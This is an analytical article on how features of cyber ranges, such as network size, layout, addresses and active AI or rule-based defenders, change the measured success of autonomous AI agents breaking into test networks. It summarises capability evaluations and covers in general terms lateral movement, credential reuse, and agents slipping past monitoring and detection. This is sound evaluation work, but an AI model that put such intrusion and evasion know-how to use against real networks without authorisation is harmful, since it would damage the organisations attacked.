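# Which Features of a Realistic Test Network Change How Well AI Agents Break In

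## What does it mean for a test result to be sensitive to realism?

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines on which people or programs can safely carry out attacks and measure how far they get. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes ranges as simulated versions of an organisation's own network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Governments, companies and universities have long used them to train staff and test products. AI evaluators now also use them to find out how well an AI agent can break into a company network without human help.

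An agent here is a language model that runs tools in a loop and decides its next action. The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model's commands to a machine, returns the output as text and stores what the model may need later. A run begins with a short instruction and some access. It ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or exhausts its budget, which evaluators set in steps, hours or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

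The agent first explores the range by listing the hosts (individual machines) it can reach and the services they offer. It then gains access to one host through a weakness, such as outdated software or a guessable password. From there it moves to other hosts, often with credentials it found along the way. It usually has to explore again after each move, because the new host can reach machines that the old one could not. The last step is to reach a goal, such as a customer database.

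Moving between hosts seems to be most of the work in an intrusion. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, cite an industry estimate that human attackers spend about 80% of their time on it. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the estimate dates from 2016 and its source white paper is no longer online. But agents do get stuck at this stage. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight ranges with 156 hosts at Fudan University. In one range, agents took over a company wiki but didn't properly search it for the passwords and notes that led onward, so the intrusion stopped there.

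### From puzzles to networks

Evaluators started with a simpler test, the capture-the-flag puzzle. A flag is a secret string placed on a host, and an agent proves it reached the host by reading the flag. A program can grade the result by comparing the agent's answer with the flag. Where people have competed on the same puzzle, their times provide a human baseline with no extra work.

Competitors publish their solutions, and models train on them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 81 papers, reports a comparison of the same agent on a fixed puzzle set and in live competitions. The comparison found 71 cases in which agents had recalled a flag from training data instead of solving the puzzle. Excluding those cases lowered mean success by 29%.

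Fresh puzzles would fix that, but they would still look very little like a company's network. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the typical puzzle as a handful of containers (lightweight stand-ins for full machines), nearly always running Linux, each able to see all the others. One quick scan shows the agent the whole network, and there are few false trails and almost no monitoring. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of agents that test systems for weaknesses, similarly argues that real work means exploring noisy targets and choosing where to focus, and that puzzles barely test either.

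A puzzle with a single flaw on a single machine also can't show whether a model can put tasks in order and recover from its own errors. A model may fail at this even if it does well at each separate task, according to *CyScenarioBench*, a description of a private test suite by Irregular, a company that evaluates models.

Missotten and colleagues point out that exercises on a range become harder to repeat as they get longer and more lifelike. They add that the model and the network both behave partly at random, so runs of the same test can end very differently.

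### Three ways to score a run

The simplest score is full completion, which records whether the agent reached the final goal. To credit partial progress, evaluators measure either the share of flags captured across the range or the number of steps completed in an attack chain that the builders defined in advance. AISI, for example, divides its corporate range The Last Ones into 32 steps.

These scores can rank agents differently on the same runs. In an invented example, two agents each make ten runs on a 32-step range. The first completes 28 steps every time and never finishes. The second finishes four runs and stalls at step 10 in the other six. The first agent scores higher on average steps (28 to 18.8) but lower on full completion (0% to 40%). No scoring rule can determine which agent is more dangerous, because that depends on whether an attacker needs one success or steady progress.

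Pooling results across networks has a similar effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked eight undefended networks and captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. It captured every flag in four of the networks, a full-completion rate of 50%. It also captured 8 of 25 flags in one larger network and 20 of 30 in another, so the average share captured per network was at least 62%. The pooled figure is lowest because the agent did worse in large networks, which hold more flags.

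Results can also depend on how repeated attempts are scored. On Liu and colleagues' multi-host ranges, Qwen-3.7-Max scores higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on a single attempt (19.5% to 12.2%) but lower on the average of three (13.0% to 15.0%). The Opus rates exclude 12 trials in which the model refused to continue. Comparisons between networks depend on the same scoring choices, so a claim that some feature "halves success" means little unless the reader knows how success was measured.

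AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that step counts do not show whether an agent stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

### How a range can differ from a real network

A fidelity dimension is one respect in which a range can be more or less like a real network. Seven of them matter here.

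| Dimension | In a simple range | Closer to a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Size and layout | A few hosts that can all reach one another | Many hosts in separate sub-networks, with limits on traffic between them |
| Addresses | The same network addresses in every run | Addresses that vary and follow no tidy pattern |
| Defences | Nothing and nobody responds | Security software, monitoring, a human or AI defender |
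| Background activity and decoys | No traffic except the agent's, and every host matters | Everyday staff activity, irrelevant hosts, traps for intruders |
| Type of weakness | One known flaw in old software | A mixture of software flaws, careless settings and reused passwords |
| Planted or unplanned route | A chain of weaknesses that the builders put there so that someone can solve the range | Whatever route happens to exist, if there is one |
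| Starting position | A foothold inside the network | Access from the public internet only |

Guides for builders name many of the same features. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), which is about training AI defenders, recommends that a virtual network reproduce at least the real network's layout, traffic, host roles, configuration and service dependencies. It does not estimate how much a score would change if a builder left one of these out.

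In practice, the dimensions also tend to change together. Of the 156 hosts that Liu and colleagues built, 113 lie off the attack chain and serve only as distractions. Anyone who compares a small range with a large one of this kind is also comparing few decoys with many.

### A definition of sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much measured success changes when one fidelity dimension changes and the rest stay fixed. Write p(a, r) for the expected success of a given agent when the dimension of interest has setting a and everything else has settings r. "Expected" means the average over a very large number of runs. The sensitivity to a change from a to b is then

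p(b, r) − p(a, r).

If an agent finishes 60% of runs on an undefended range and 45% on the same range with monitoring switched on, its sensitivity to monitoring is minus 15 percentage points. This comparison holds the other conditions, r, fixed. They include the model, the harness, the budget and the other features of the network, so a sensitivity measured for one agent on one range need not hold for another.

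Under this definition, the way to test for sensitivity is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one feature to see what difference it makes. *AgentLSD* (2026) describes a way to do this with puzzles by adding, removing or altering a single item while keeping the weakness, the solution and the flag the same. The study focuses on misleading content, but the same design would work for a network.

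The definition is strict enough to exclude a comparison from Liu and colleagues that nearly meets it. GPT-5.5, run in the Codex harness, averaged 31.7% over three attempts when it knew only the entry address of each range, and 46.3% when the prompt also contained a map of the network and details of its weaknesses. The networks were identical, so, chance aside, the 14.6-point difference comes from the briefing. But the fuller briefing added two kinds of information, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

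With few runs, chance alone can produce a large difference between two settings. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at both settings and an evaluator makes ten runs at each. The standard error of the measured difference, its typical distance from the true difference, is the square root of (0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 22 percentage points. A gap of 20 points would then be unremarkable, even though the feature has no effect. With a hundred runs at each setting, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

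We need to know how sensitive a test result is to realism to judge whether it carries over to real networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with human professionals on a live enterprise network, on the grounds that existing benchmarks lack the scope and noise of live systems. But few organisations will offer their networks for every new model, so most evidence will still come from ranges. AISI says its own ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. If adding these barely changes how often agents succeed, AISI's scores are a fair guide to how agents would do against defended companies, but if success drops sharply, the scores are a guide only to poorly defended ones.

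Sources disagree even about whether unrealistic tests overstate or understate what agents can do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* argues that puzzles may systematically overstate what agents could do in practice, because they identify the target for the agent and nobody defends it. Irregular concludes that tests of isolated tasks understate the risk. Its reasoning is hard to follow, because a test that conceals failures should make a model look more capable than it is. Neither source measures the effect of one feature at a time.

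The other decision is where builders should focus their effort. Ghanem remarks that the people with the skills to build good ranges are mostly busy defending real networks. A month of such a person's work on simulated office traffic is largely wasted unless the traffic changes the result.

### When two features change at once

In an invented example, an agent attacks two ranges. It finishes 80% of its runs in the first, where all hosts can reach each other and nothing responds to the attack. It finishes 30% in the second, which has separate sub-networks and active defences. The added realism lowers the completion rate by 50 percentage points, but the comparison can't show how much of that drop is due to the layout, because the defences changed too.

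Nobody can tell, because the evaluator never tried a divided network without defences or an open network with defences. Each row of the table fills in those two missing results differently, and all the rows are consistent with the two results the evaluator has.

| Invented case | Open, undefended (seen) | Divided, undefended (not seen) | Open, defended (not seen) | Divided, defended (seen) | Main effect of layout | Main effect of defences |
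|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences do nearly all the harm | 80% | 75% | 35% | 30% | −5 | −45 |
| Layout does nearly all the harm | 80% | 35% | 75% | 30% | −45 | −5 |
| Mostly the combination hurts | 80% | 75% | 75% | 30% | −25 | −25 |

This is confounding, in which two causes change together, so we cannot tell their effects apart. A thousand runs on each of the two ranges would measure the 50-point gap very precisely but still would not show what caused it.

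A factor's main effect is the average change in success it causes, taken over the settings of the other factors. In the case where success falls mainly when both factors are present, dividing the network lowers success by 5 points without defences and by 45 points with them, an average of 25. That average hides an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. The interaction here is 40 points, the difference between the two drops. It might arise if a divided network forced the agent to make more noise, which matters only when defences can detect it. Factorial experiments test the factors in combination to separate these cases.

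Published ranges have the same problem as the invented pair. Liu and colleagues built eight ranges. One has 15 hosts in three sub-networks and requires the agent to get past defences, while another has 23 hosts in six sub-networks and no such requirement. The best agents took nearly everything in some of the eight and got no further than the entry point in others, but the designs differ in too many ways for anyone to say why. Comparisons between models can have the same problem. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, so the gap between their scores reflects the harness as well as the model.

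### Floor and ceiling

Even a clean ablation can miss a real effect if the agent is much too strong or much too weak for the range. A ceiling is a success rate so close to 100% that it hides a real difference in difficulty, and a floor is the same problem near 0%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an example of a floor. On the easy challenges of one test suite, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 14%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest grade, so those results alone would make the two look equally capable.

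Both extremes can occur on a single range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Adding a mild obstacle to such a range would probably not change any of the three models' scores.

Evaluators can bring a score down from the ceiling by making the task harder or the token budget smaller. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens each. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without this limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they can manage. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. Any sensitivity to realism measured under such a limit describes an agent with a small token budget.

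Changes in percentage points can be misleading when an agent's success rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a new defence halves an agent's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An agent at 50% drops to 33%, a loss of 17 points, but an agent at 98% drops only to 96%, and one at 2% drops to 1%. The defence is equally effective in all three cases, but because the drop in points is much larger for the middle agent, an evaluator could easily mistake the pattern for an interaction between the defence and the model.

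## Do the size, layout and addresses of the network change how far agents get?

MHBench, an open-source collection of test networks from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a language model can carry an attack across many machines. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) began with 10 networks of 25 to 50 hosts. The final version keeps 10 hand-designed layouts and adds 30 generated from a set of rules, for a total of 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The networks run on virtual machines, and nobody defends them.

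The hand-designed layouts come from public reports of real breaches, standard designs for company networks and shapes that earlier researchers had used.

| Network | Hosts | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax copy | 50 | Two web servers in front of 48 databases. A file on one web server holds the logins for all 48. |
| Colonial Pipeline copy | 45 | Two office networks and one industrial network. The agent starts inside an office network. |
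| Enterprise B | 40 | Web servers, two staff networks and a database network. One staff machine has access to every database. |
| Enterprise A | 30 | Ten web servers, ten staff machines and ten databases. One database machine manages the other nine. |
| Dumbbell (two versions) | 30 | 15 web servers, each with the login for its own database. |
| Chain (two versions) | 25 | Each machine holds the login for one other machine. |
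| Star (two versions) | 25 | A single network in which each machine has one of three weaknesses. |

Dumbbell, Chain and Star each have an easier and a harder version with the same machines and connections. In the harder version, the agent also needs administrator rights on a machine before it can read the data there. These pairs are close to ablations because each machine takes more work while the network's size and layout stay the same.

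In the first tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran ordinary commands on an attack machine. Each model had five trials on each network, and only its best trial counted. Sonnet 3.7 copied 11 of the 25 files from the easier Chain network. No model got any data out of the other nine networks.

The Chain has the longest route of the ten, since an agent can only reach each new machine by finding its login. The models still made progress there, so the length of the route can't be what stopped them everywhere else. They probably made progress because every link in the Chain is the same problem: find the login, use it, find the file and copy it out.

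Sonnet 3.7 fell from 11 files to none on the harder Chain. This is a rare measured difference with size and layout held fixed, but it rests on very few runs. If Sonnet had a one-in-five chance of getting anywhere on the harder Chain, it would still fail all five trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The other two models scored zero on both versions, so their results can't show whether the harder version lowered performance.

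Singer and colleagues then gave a wider set of models Incalmo, a harness that turns short instructions, such as scanning a network, into working commands. Each model again had five trials per network, this time with a 75-minute limit. In nine of the ten networks, at least one model reached some of the goals, and in five, at least one model reached all of them.

The largest network, the Equifax copy, was one of the easier ones. All six models in the main comparison took some data from it, and four took everything. To see where attacks stopped, the team divided each attack into states, such as having found a login or taken control of a machine. The Equifax copy has 246 states. Four models reached only 0.8% of them, or about two, with ordinary commands, but more than 99% with the harness. With ordinary commands the models never got past the entrance, so the network's 50 hosts were not what stopped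 them. Once inside, they needed one file to open all 48 databases.

Every model failed on Enterprise B, which has ten fewer hosts. Singer and colleagues explain that the agent had to scan the network twice, once from outside to find the web servers and once from inside to find a machine that manages the databases. Even the best models skipped the second scan and targeted other machines. The team partly blames its own harness, which suggests routes to the model without accounting for which sub-networks can reach which others.

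The results were similar in the larger collection of 40 networks, where the best earlier system succeeded in 3 and Incalmo in 37. Incalmo's three failures were all in networks that needed scans from both outside and inside.

One system had only three successes and the other only three failures, so almost any feature could appear to explain the difference between success and failure. Forty networks should otherwise be enough to compare the effects of size and layout. What the three failures have in common is a useful clue, mainly because a much stronger model met the same kind of obstacle in a later study.

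### The eight-network baseline

In that study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked eight undefended networks in sessions of at most 60 minutes. The networks were MHBench scenarios of 2 to 30 hosts, some of them cut down from the originals. The paper reports only one score per scenario, so we can't tell how much scores would vary between runs.

| Scenario | Flags captured |
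|---|---|
| Four smaller scenarios together | 39 of 39 |
| Star | 8 of 25 |
| EnterpriseA | 20 of 30 |
| Two remaining scenarios together | 0 of 70 |
| All eight | 67 of 164 |

The figures for the four smaller scenarios and the last two are the published totals minus the published scores. The agent captured everything in small networks and much less in large ones, which at first sight suggests that size matters a great deal.

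But 70 of the 97 flags the agent missed were in the two scenarios where it captured none. Without those scenarios, its score would be 67 of 94, or 71%, instead of 41%. If the agent failed at the entrance to both, as the earlier models did in the Equifax copy, the size of those networks did not affect the result. The number of flags is also a poor measure of network size here. No scenario has more than 30 hosts, so at least one of these two must have more flags than hosts.

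### Why the number of machines misleads

EnterpriseA has 30 hosts but only a few distinct problems. Its ten web servers all run software with the same flaw, and the same default password gives administrator rights on each. Every web server also stores a key that opens a staff machine, where the same password also works. An agent that can take over one web server and one staff machine can therefore take over all twenty.

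Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 flags in 22 minutes, and the paper gives the same time for its first flag. Both can be true if the agent worked out one route and then used it on every similar machine almost at once. The same pattern appears on EquifaxSmall, a six-host version of the Equifax network, where the agent captured its first flag at 29 minutes and had all six in under 30. On these figures, the agent took less time to capture 20 machines than to capture six.

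The agent missed the other ten flags because it never discovered how to get into the databases' separate sub-network. The way in is through a badly configured service on the machine that manages the databases. The agent had up to 38 minutes left, so the time limit is unlikely to be the reason.

The earlier models failed at a very similar step in Enterprise B. In both cases, agents controlled machines inside the network but failed to find the one that led to the databases. The two studies used different models and harnesses, so it is more likely that the layout itself was the obstacle. In a divided network, an agent has to realise after each move that it may now see parts of the network it couldn't see before.

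Even so, a divided network doesn't always stop an agent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also describes a professional training range with about 20 hosts in seven sub-networks. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the range's internal layout from name records, routing tables and firewall rules, and took control of 11 of the 13 hosts it found. The session had no time limit and lasted a little over four hours.

The score for EnterpriseA also depends heavily on where the flags are. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* counted flags on all three groups of machines, so the agent scored 67%. The goal in Singer and colleagues' original version was to take data from the ten databases, and by that measure the same run would have scored zero.

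The agent's result on Star, where it captured only 8 of 25 flags, is harder to explain by layout, because Star is a single network and no machine sits behind another. In the original design, each machine has one of three weaknesses, which would put about eight machines in each group. An agent that learned to exploit only one weakness and tried it on every machine would therefore capture about eight flags. This explanation is a guess, because the published score does not show which machines the agent broke into. The agent may instead have run out of time.

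An invented example shows how much repetition can matter. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving any new problem and can solve every copy of a problem it has already solved. Three networks each have 30 machines, with one flag on each machine.

| Invented network of 30 machines | Expected share of flags | Chance of capturing every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of ten identical machines, each group behind the last | 65% | 51% |
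| 30 different machines, all reachable from the start | 80% | 0.1% |
| 30 different machines, each behind the last | 13% | 0.1% |

For the grouped network, the chances of reaching and solving the three groups are 0.8, 0.8² and 0.8³, and the expected share is their average. The expected share ranges from 13% to 80% across the rows, even though the agent's skill and the number of hosts stay the same. The choice of score also matters, because the network with 30 different reachable machines is the easiest when scored by flags but nearly impossible when scored by full completion.

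### Route length, distinct problems or time?

The other undefended results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* allow only a rough comparison of these explanations. The study includes two professional ranges and two commercial training networks from the company Hack The Box, called P.O.O. and Dante. Claude Opus 4.5 attacked P.O.O. and Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the rest.

| Network | Hosts | Result with no defender | Time |
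|---|---|---|---|
| P.O.O. | 2 | 5 of 5 flags | 77 minutes |
| EquifaxSmall | 6 | 6 of 6 flags | Under 30 minutes |
| Dante | 15 | 14 of 27 flags | About 8 hours |
| Two-organisation range | About 15 | Every host | About 48 hours over five sessions |
| Company range | About 20 | 11 of 13 hosts found | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| EnterpriseA | 30 | 20 of 30 flags | 22 minutes |

Network size was a poor predictor of how long the agent took in these tests. The agent needed longer for two machines in P.O.O. than for twenty in EnterpriseA. The fairest comparison is between the two professional ranges, because they were tested with the same model and the same measure of success. The smaller range took more than eleven times as long as the larger one.

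The length of the route predicts progress slightly better. The agent finished EquifaxSmall, which takes two stages from the entrance to the databases, but got through only two of the four stages in EnterpriseA. However, the agent did poorly on Star, which has almost no route to follow. With ordinary commands, the early-2025 models made progress only on the Chain, which suggests that a long route may be easy if every link is alike.

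The number of distinct problems in a network fits more of the results. EnterpriseA and EquifaxSmall have few. Dante mixes Linux and Windows machines, a firewall and several kinds of weakness, and the agent stopped at about half the flags. The two-organisation range contains a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate account systems, so the agent had to work out an attack on each. The turning point came when it cracked an administrator password shared by several machines, which gave it access to six hosts at once. In EnterpriseA, the agent missed ten flags because it missed one connection. The number of machines behind a step affects the score much more than it affects the difficulty.

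This explanation came after the results were known. Nobody counted the distinct problems in these networks before the runs, and the count depends on what one treats as distinct. The networks also differ in other ways. For example, the two-organisation range had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts, which could account for much of the extra time.

Time limits explain only some of the results. On Dante, Opus 4.6 reached 14 flags both working alone and as a group of independent agents, each time after about eight hours. A third set-up, a team of agents that could message one another, reached 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. The matching totals suggest an obstacle that more time would not have removed. In Singer and colleagues' tests, models with the Incalmo harness often stopped on their own after reaching one goal, although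 other targets remained.

On the two-organisation range, more time did seem to help. The agent controlled 3 hosts at the end of a session of about four hours, 8 after one of eleven hours, and all of them after one of 22 hours. The trend is not clear, because a ten-hour session also ended with only 3 and the researchers were trying different set-ups along the way. Still, an evaluator who had stopped every session after an hour would have concluded that the range was nearly impossible.

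The one-hour limit may have lowered some of the MHBench scores for the same reason. The complete successes that Singer and colleagues recorded took up to 70 minutes, so a 60-minute limit would have turned the slowest into partial results. The limit is therefore a plausible cause of the low score in Star and of the two zeros, but it doesn't explain EnterpriseA.

Extra machines can also help an attacker. Suppose each machine on a network independently has a 1% chance of a serious weakness that the agent can use. With 30 machines, the chance that at least one has such a weakness is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With several hundred, it is nearly certain. The live comparison of agents and human professionals took place on a university network that, according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had about 8,000 hosts, and the best agent outperformed nine of the ten humans. The builders of a range usually decide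 how many ways in it has, so adding machines need not help the attacker in this way. But duplicate machines do provide spare routes. When a defender protected one of the two web servers in EquifaxSmall, the agent went in through the other.

So the apparent effect of size in the eight-network baseline comes mostly from what builders tend to add as a network grows. Copies of existing machines give the agent more flags for the same work, while new kinds of machine or new divisions between sub-networks give it more to solve. None of these results strictly measures sensitivity to size, because no two of the networks differ in size alone.

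### Testing agents on a rearranged network

Other research studies how agents perform on networks that differ from the ones they practised on. Most of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to prefer those that earn points for success. The program may learn how to attack networks in general, or only that a certain action works on a certain machine.

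*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier studies, many of them about defenders. Eight tested programs on layouts they had not trained on, though three gave no figures. In a 2024 study by Nyberg and Johnson, an ordinary neural network needed retraining when the layout changed, while one that treated the network as a graph of connected machines worked on new layouts without it. In another study, defenders on a 13-host network did worse on unfamiliar networks, even when several worked together. Attackers trained in NASimEmu, a 2023 system that gave them a new layout in every episode, could then handle layouts they had never seen.

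These studies showed that a reinforcement learner can depend heavily on the layout it trained on. They are less useful for identifying which part of the layout it depends on, because many changed more than one thing at once, such as the size of the network, the position of the goal or the form of the agent's input.

Ondřej and colleagues changed only the addresses in a simulated company network, which had five staff machines, five servers and an outside machine to receive stolen data. They made six versions with different host and sub-network addresses but the same services, firewall rules and goal. The agents that needed training practised on five versions, and every agent then faced the sixth. Agents started each run on a random staff machine and had 100 steps to find the data on a server and send it to the outside machine.

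Addresses can affect how well a learning agent does because they are part of every action. The simulator has only five types of action, such as scanning a network or searching a host for data, but each action also includes a source and a target. With 11 hosts, 4 networks, 13 services and 5 pieces of data, there are 1,034 possible combinations. An agent that has learned which of these combinations work may be unable to use what it learned once the addresses change.

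| Agent | How it decides | Success on familiar addresses | Success on new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any valid action | Not reported | 6% |
| DDQN | Reinforcement learning on a text description that includes addresses | 100% | 0% |
| DQN, two versions | Reinforcement learning on 12 measurements that leave addresses out | 25% and 35% | 2% and 2–3% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | Reinforcement learning with roles in place of addresses | 95% in four of five training runs | 66% |
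| MAML | Learns to adapt, then practises on the new version | 35–42% late in training | 40% |
| Reptile | A simpler way of learning to adapt | Unstable | 3% |
| LLM-BERT | A language model analyses the situation and smaller trained models choose the action | 52% | 52% |
| ReAct | A language model chooses each action, with no training on the network | Does not apply | 95% |

The DDQN agent's performance fell the most. It uses a ready-made language encoder to turn the description of the network into a long list of numbers, and learns which actions suit which lists. Ondřej and colleagues plotted the lists for the same network under four sets of addresses and found four separate clusters. The agent treated a new set of addresses as a new kind of situation, so it could not apply what it had learned.

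The paper contradicts itself about this agent. The results section reports a 100% success rate on all five training versions, but a later section reports a success rate of zero on one of those versions. One possible reason is that the agent trained on the five versions in sequence and forgot the earlier ones. If so, forgetting would also explain some of its failure on the sixth version.

The DQN results are even weaker evidence about addresses. The agent's input is 12 measurements, such as how many services a host runs and how many connections it has. None of them contains an address, so changing the addresses should not change the input. The agent's success rate fell by 23 points in one version and about 33 in the other, but the training differed too. The higher scores come from training and testing on a single network, and the lower ones from training on five networks and testing on a sixth.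 The lower scores were below random choice, which suggests that the agent learned the five-network task badly.

Conceptual Q-learning raises a similar puzzle. It identifies a machine by its role, for instance as a host under its control that offers a certain service, so a change of address alone shouldn't lower its score. Yet it averaged 66% over 100 repeats of the test, far better than the other reinforcement learners but below the 95% it had reached in most of its training runs. The repeats all used the same sixth version, so they can't show whether that version was simply hard for this agent.

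MAML is the only agent that scored well after practising on the new network, but it practised for 150 episodes before the test, and an attacker inside a real company would rarely get that many attempts.

### Do addresses matter to language models?

The ReAct agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and won 250 of 263 runs on the sixth version. At each step it read a description of what it had found so far and its ten most recent actions, then chose the next one. It had no learned behavior tied to particular addresses. It lost 12 runs because it repeatedly tried actions that the simulator did not accept, and one because it ran out of steps.

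Addresses may still affect this agent's results, despite the 95%. It never trained on any version, so all six were equally new to it, and the way to see the effect of addresses is to compare its results on different sets of them. Ondřej and colleagues ran the same agent on the other five versions while collecting training data for LLM-BERT. Its wins ranged from 142 on one version to 199 on another. If it made the same number of attempts on each, it won 40% more runs with the best set of addresses than with the worst.

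The number of useful actions per win also varied, from about nine on the easiest version to about nineteen on the hardest, even though only the addresses are supposed to differ between versions. The researchers suggest that new addresses may change the order in which the model sees its options, which could affect which one it picks. That would be a real effect of addresses, but it would depend on how the harness presents them.

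LLM-BERT's success rate was almost the same on familiar and new addresses, but its wins took an average of 29 steps on the new ones, compared with 13 on the familiar ones. LLM-BERT may have been slower only because the sixth version, which had the new addresses, was harder. ReAct also took about 28 steps per win on that version, and had needed the fewest actions on the familiar version used in this comparison.

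If an agent learns by reinforcement on one network, changing the addresses can make everything it learned useless, at least when its input includes them. A language-model agent can usually start again from what it observes on the new network. Training a language model on a particular test range could bring back some of this problem, but it is mildly reassuring that LLM-BERT's trained parts still worked on addresses that were not in their training data.

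This result may not carry over directly to real networks, for two reasons. The addresses in the experiment were unfamiliar but still tidy, because the training versions all used ordinary blocks of consecutive addresses. Also, one scan action in the simulator covers a whole sub-network, so the agent never has to guess where machines might be. On a real network with scattered addresses, a search of the obvious places could miss an entire sub-network. The agents in Enterprise A and Enterprise B failed because they didn't find a machine they needed. Untidy addresses might make that kind of failure more common, but this experiment could not detect it.

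## Do active defenders change the result?

Defences can act on an attacking agent in three ways. Detection records suspicious activity and raises alerts. Automatic blocking follows fixed rules, as when a server locks an account after several wrong passwords or the endpoint protection on AISI's Zero Energy range stops a program. A responding defender, human or AI, reads the alerts and chooses a response, such as changing a password or disconnecting a machine. The word "defended" often covers all three in published tests, although they affect an agent's score very differently.

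Detection can't directly lower an agent's score if nobody acts on the alerts, because the agent's commands still return the same output and lead to the same machines. In the notation used for sensitivity, p(b, r) = p(a, r). An agent that knows about the monitoring might slow down to avoid it and run out of budget, but the lower score would then come from the agent's own change in behaviour. Monitoring can even help an attacker, because monitoring systems are also machines with passwords on them.

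Alerts can change an agent's score once they have a consequence. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of setting off an alert that ends the run. An agent that needs 30 actions finishes undetected 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and one that needs 100 actions finishes undetected 37% of the time. If alerts didn't end the run, both might score 100%.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the system that raises the alerts. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to attack a staging copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same detection systems as the live one. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and looked for data that such a researcher shouldn't be able to read. For under £150, one model found a five-step route to other users' work.

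A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the hosts, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI describes no blocking or response, so neither system could have changed what the agent reached. If an alert had ended the run, the advanced system might well have stopped the agent, but the basic one would not have. AISI doesn't report what share of the agent's actions the advanced system flagged, so a range builder can't take a detection rate from this exercise.

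### When detection ends the run

In *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues (2024) penalized detection in this way. They tested agents in NetSecGame, a simulated network with a built-in defender that they could switch on or off. The defender uses fixed rules to look for repeated actions, with some randomness in what it catches. The run ends when it catches the attacker.

The small version of the network has five servers and one staff machine, and the full version has five of each. The language-model agent used GPT-4 and made 30 runs in each setting, with at most 60 actions per run. Addresses and the location of the data varied between runs.

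| Agent | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| Random choice without repeats | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |

With an active defender, GPT-4's success rate fell by 17 percentage points on the small network and 50 on the full one. On the small network, GPT-4 failed five runs with the defender and none without it, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the defender had no effect. The drop on the full network is far too large to be chance. In those runs, the defender caught the agent 13 times, and the agent ran out of actions twice.

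The table also shows an interaction between the defender and the size of the network. Four extra staff machines made no measurable difference to GPT-4's score without a defender, but lowered it by 33 points with one. The standard error of that interaction is about 11 points. Rigaki and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes scanned one host after another for services, which can trigger the defender. More hosts would mean more scanning, which is penalized only when a defender is present. However, GPT-4 scored at the ceiling on both networks without a defender, which could hide the larger one being somewhat harder even then.

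Q-learning did better with the defender present. It trained for 50,000 runs in each setting, and Rigaki and colleagues suggest that getting caught helped it learn better behavior. GPT-4 had no such training, and its instructions did not tell it to avoid detection. So when an agent trains on the range, adding a defender can make the test harder but also improve the agent's training.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a real security team can't end an intrusion just by noticing it. The experiment still isolates the defender's effect better than most later work, because the researchers changed only the defender and ran every setting more than once.

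### One defended machine or all of them

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders could change the network during the attack. The attacker in these tests was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own hardware. The smaller model is a very weak hacker, since it captured no flags in any of the eight MHBench scenarios when tested as an attacker.

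The researchers tried three placements: one defender on a single host, a separate defender on every host, and one defender on a management machine with full control of all hosts. They used two of the MHBench networks, EquifaxSmall (6 hosts) and EnterpriseA (30 hosts), with the same one-hour limit as in the undefended tests. Costs in the table are for the defender only, and times are minutes until the attacker's first flag.

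| Network and placement | Flags (Opus defends) | First flag | Cost | Flags (alias2-mini defends) | First flag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall, no defender | 6 of 6 | 29 | – | 6 of 6 | 29 | – |
| One web server | 4 | 53 | $10.39 | 4 | 38 | $7.88 |
| Every host | 0 | – | $11 | 0 | – | $51 |
| Central manager | 0 | – | $2.81 | 0 | – | $6.41 |
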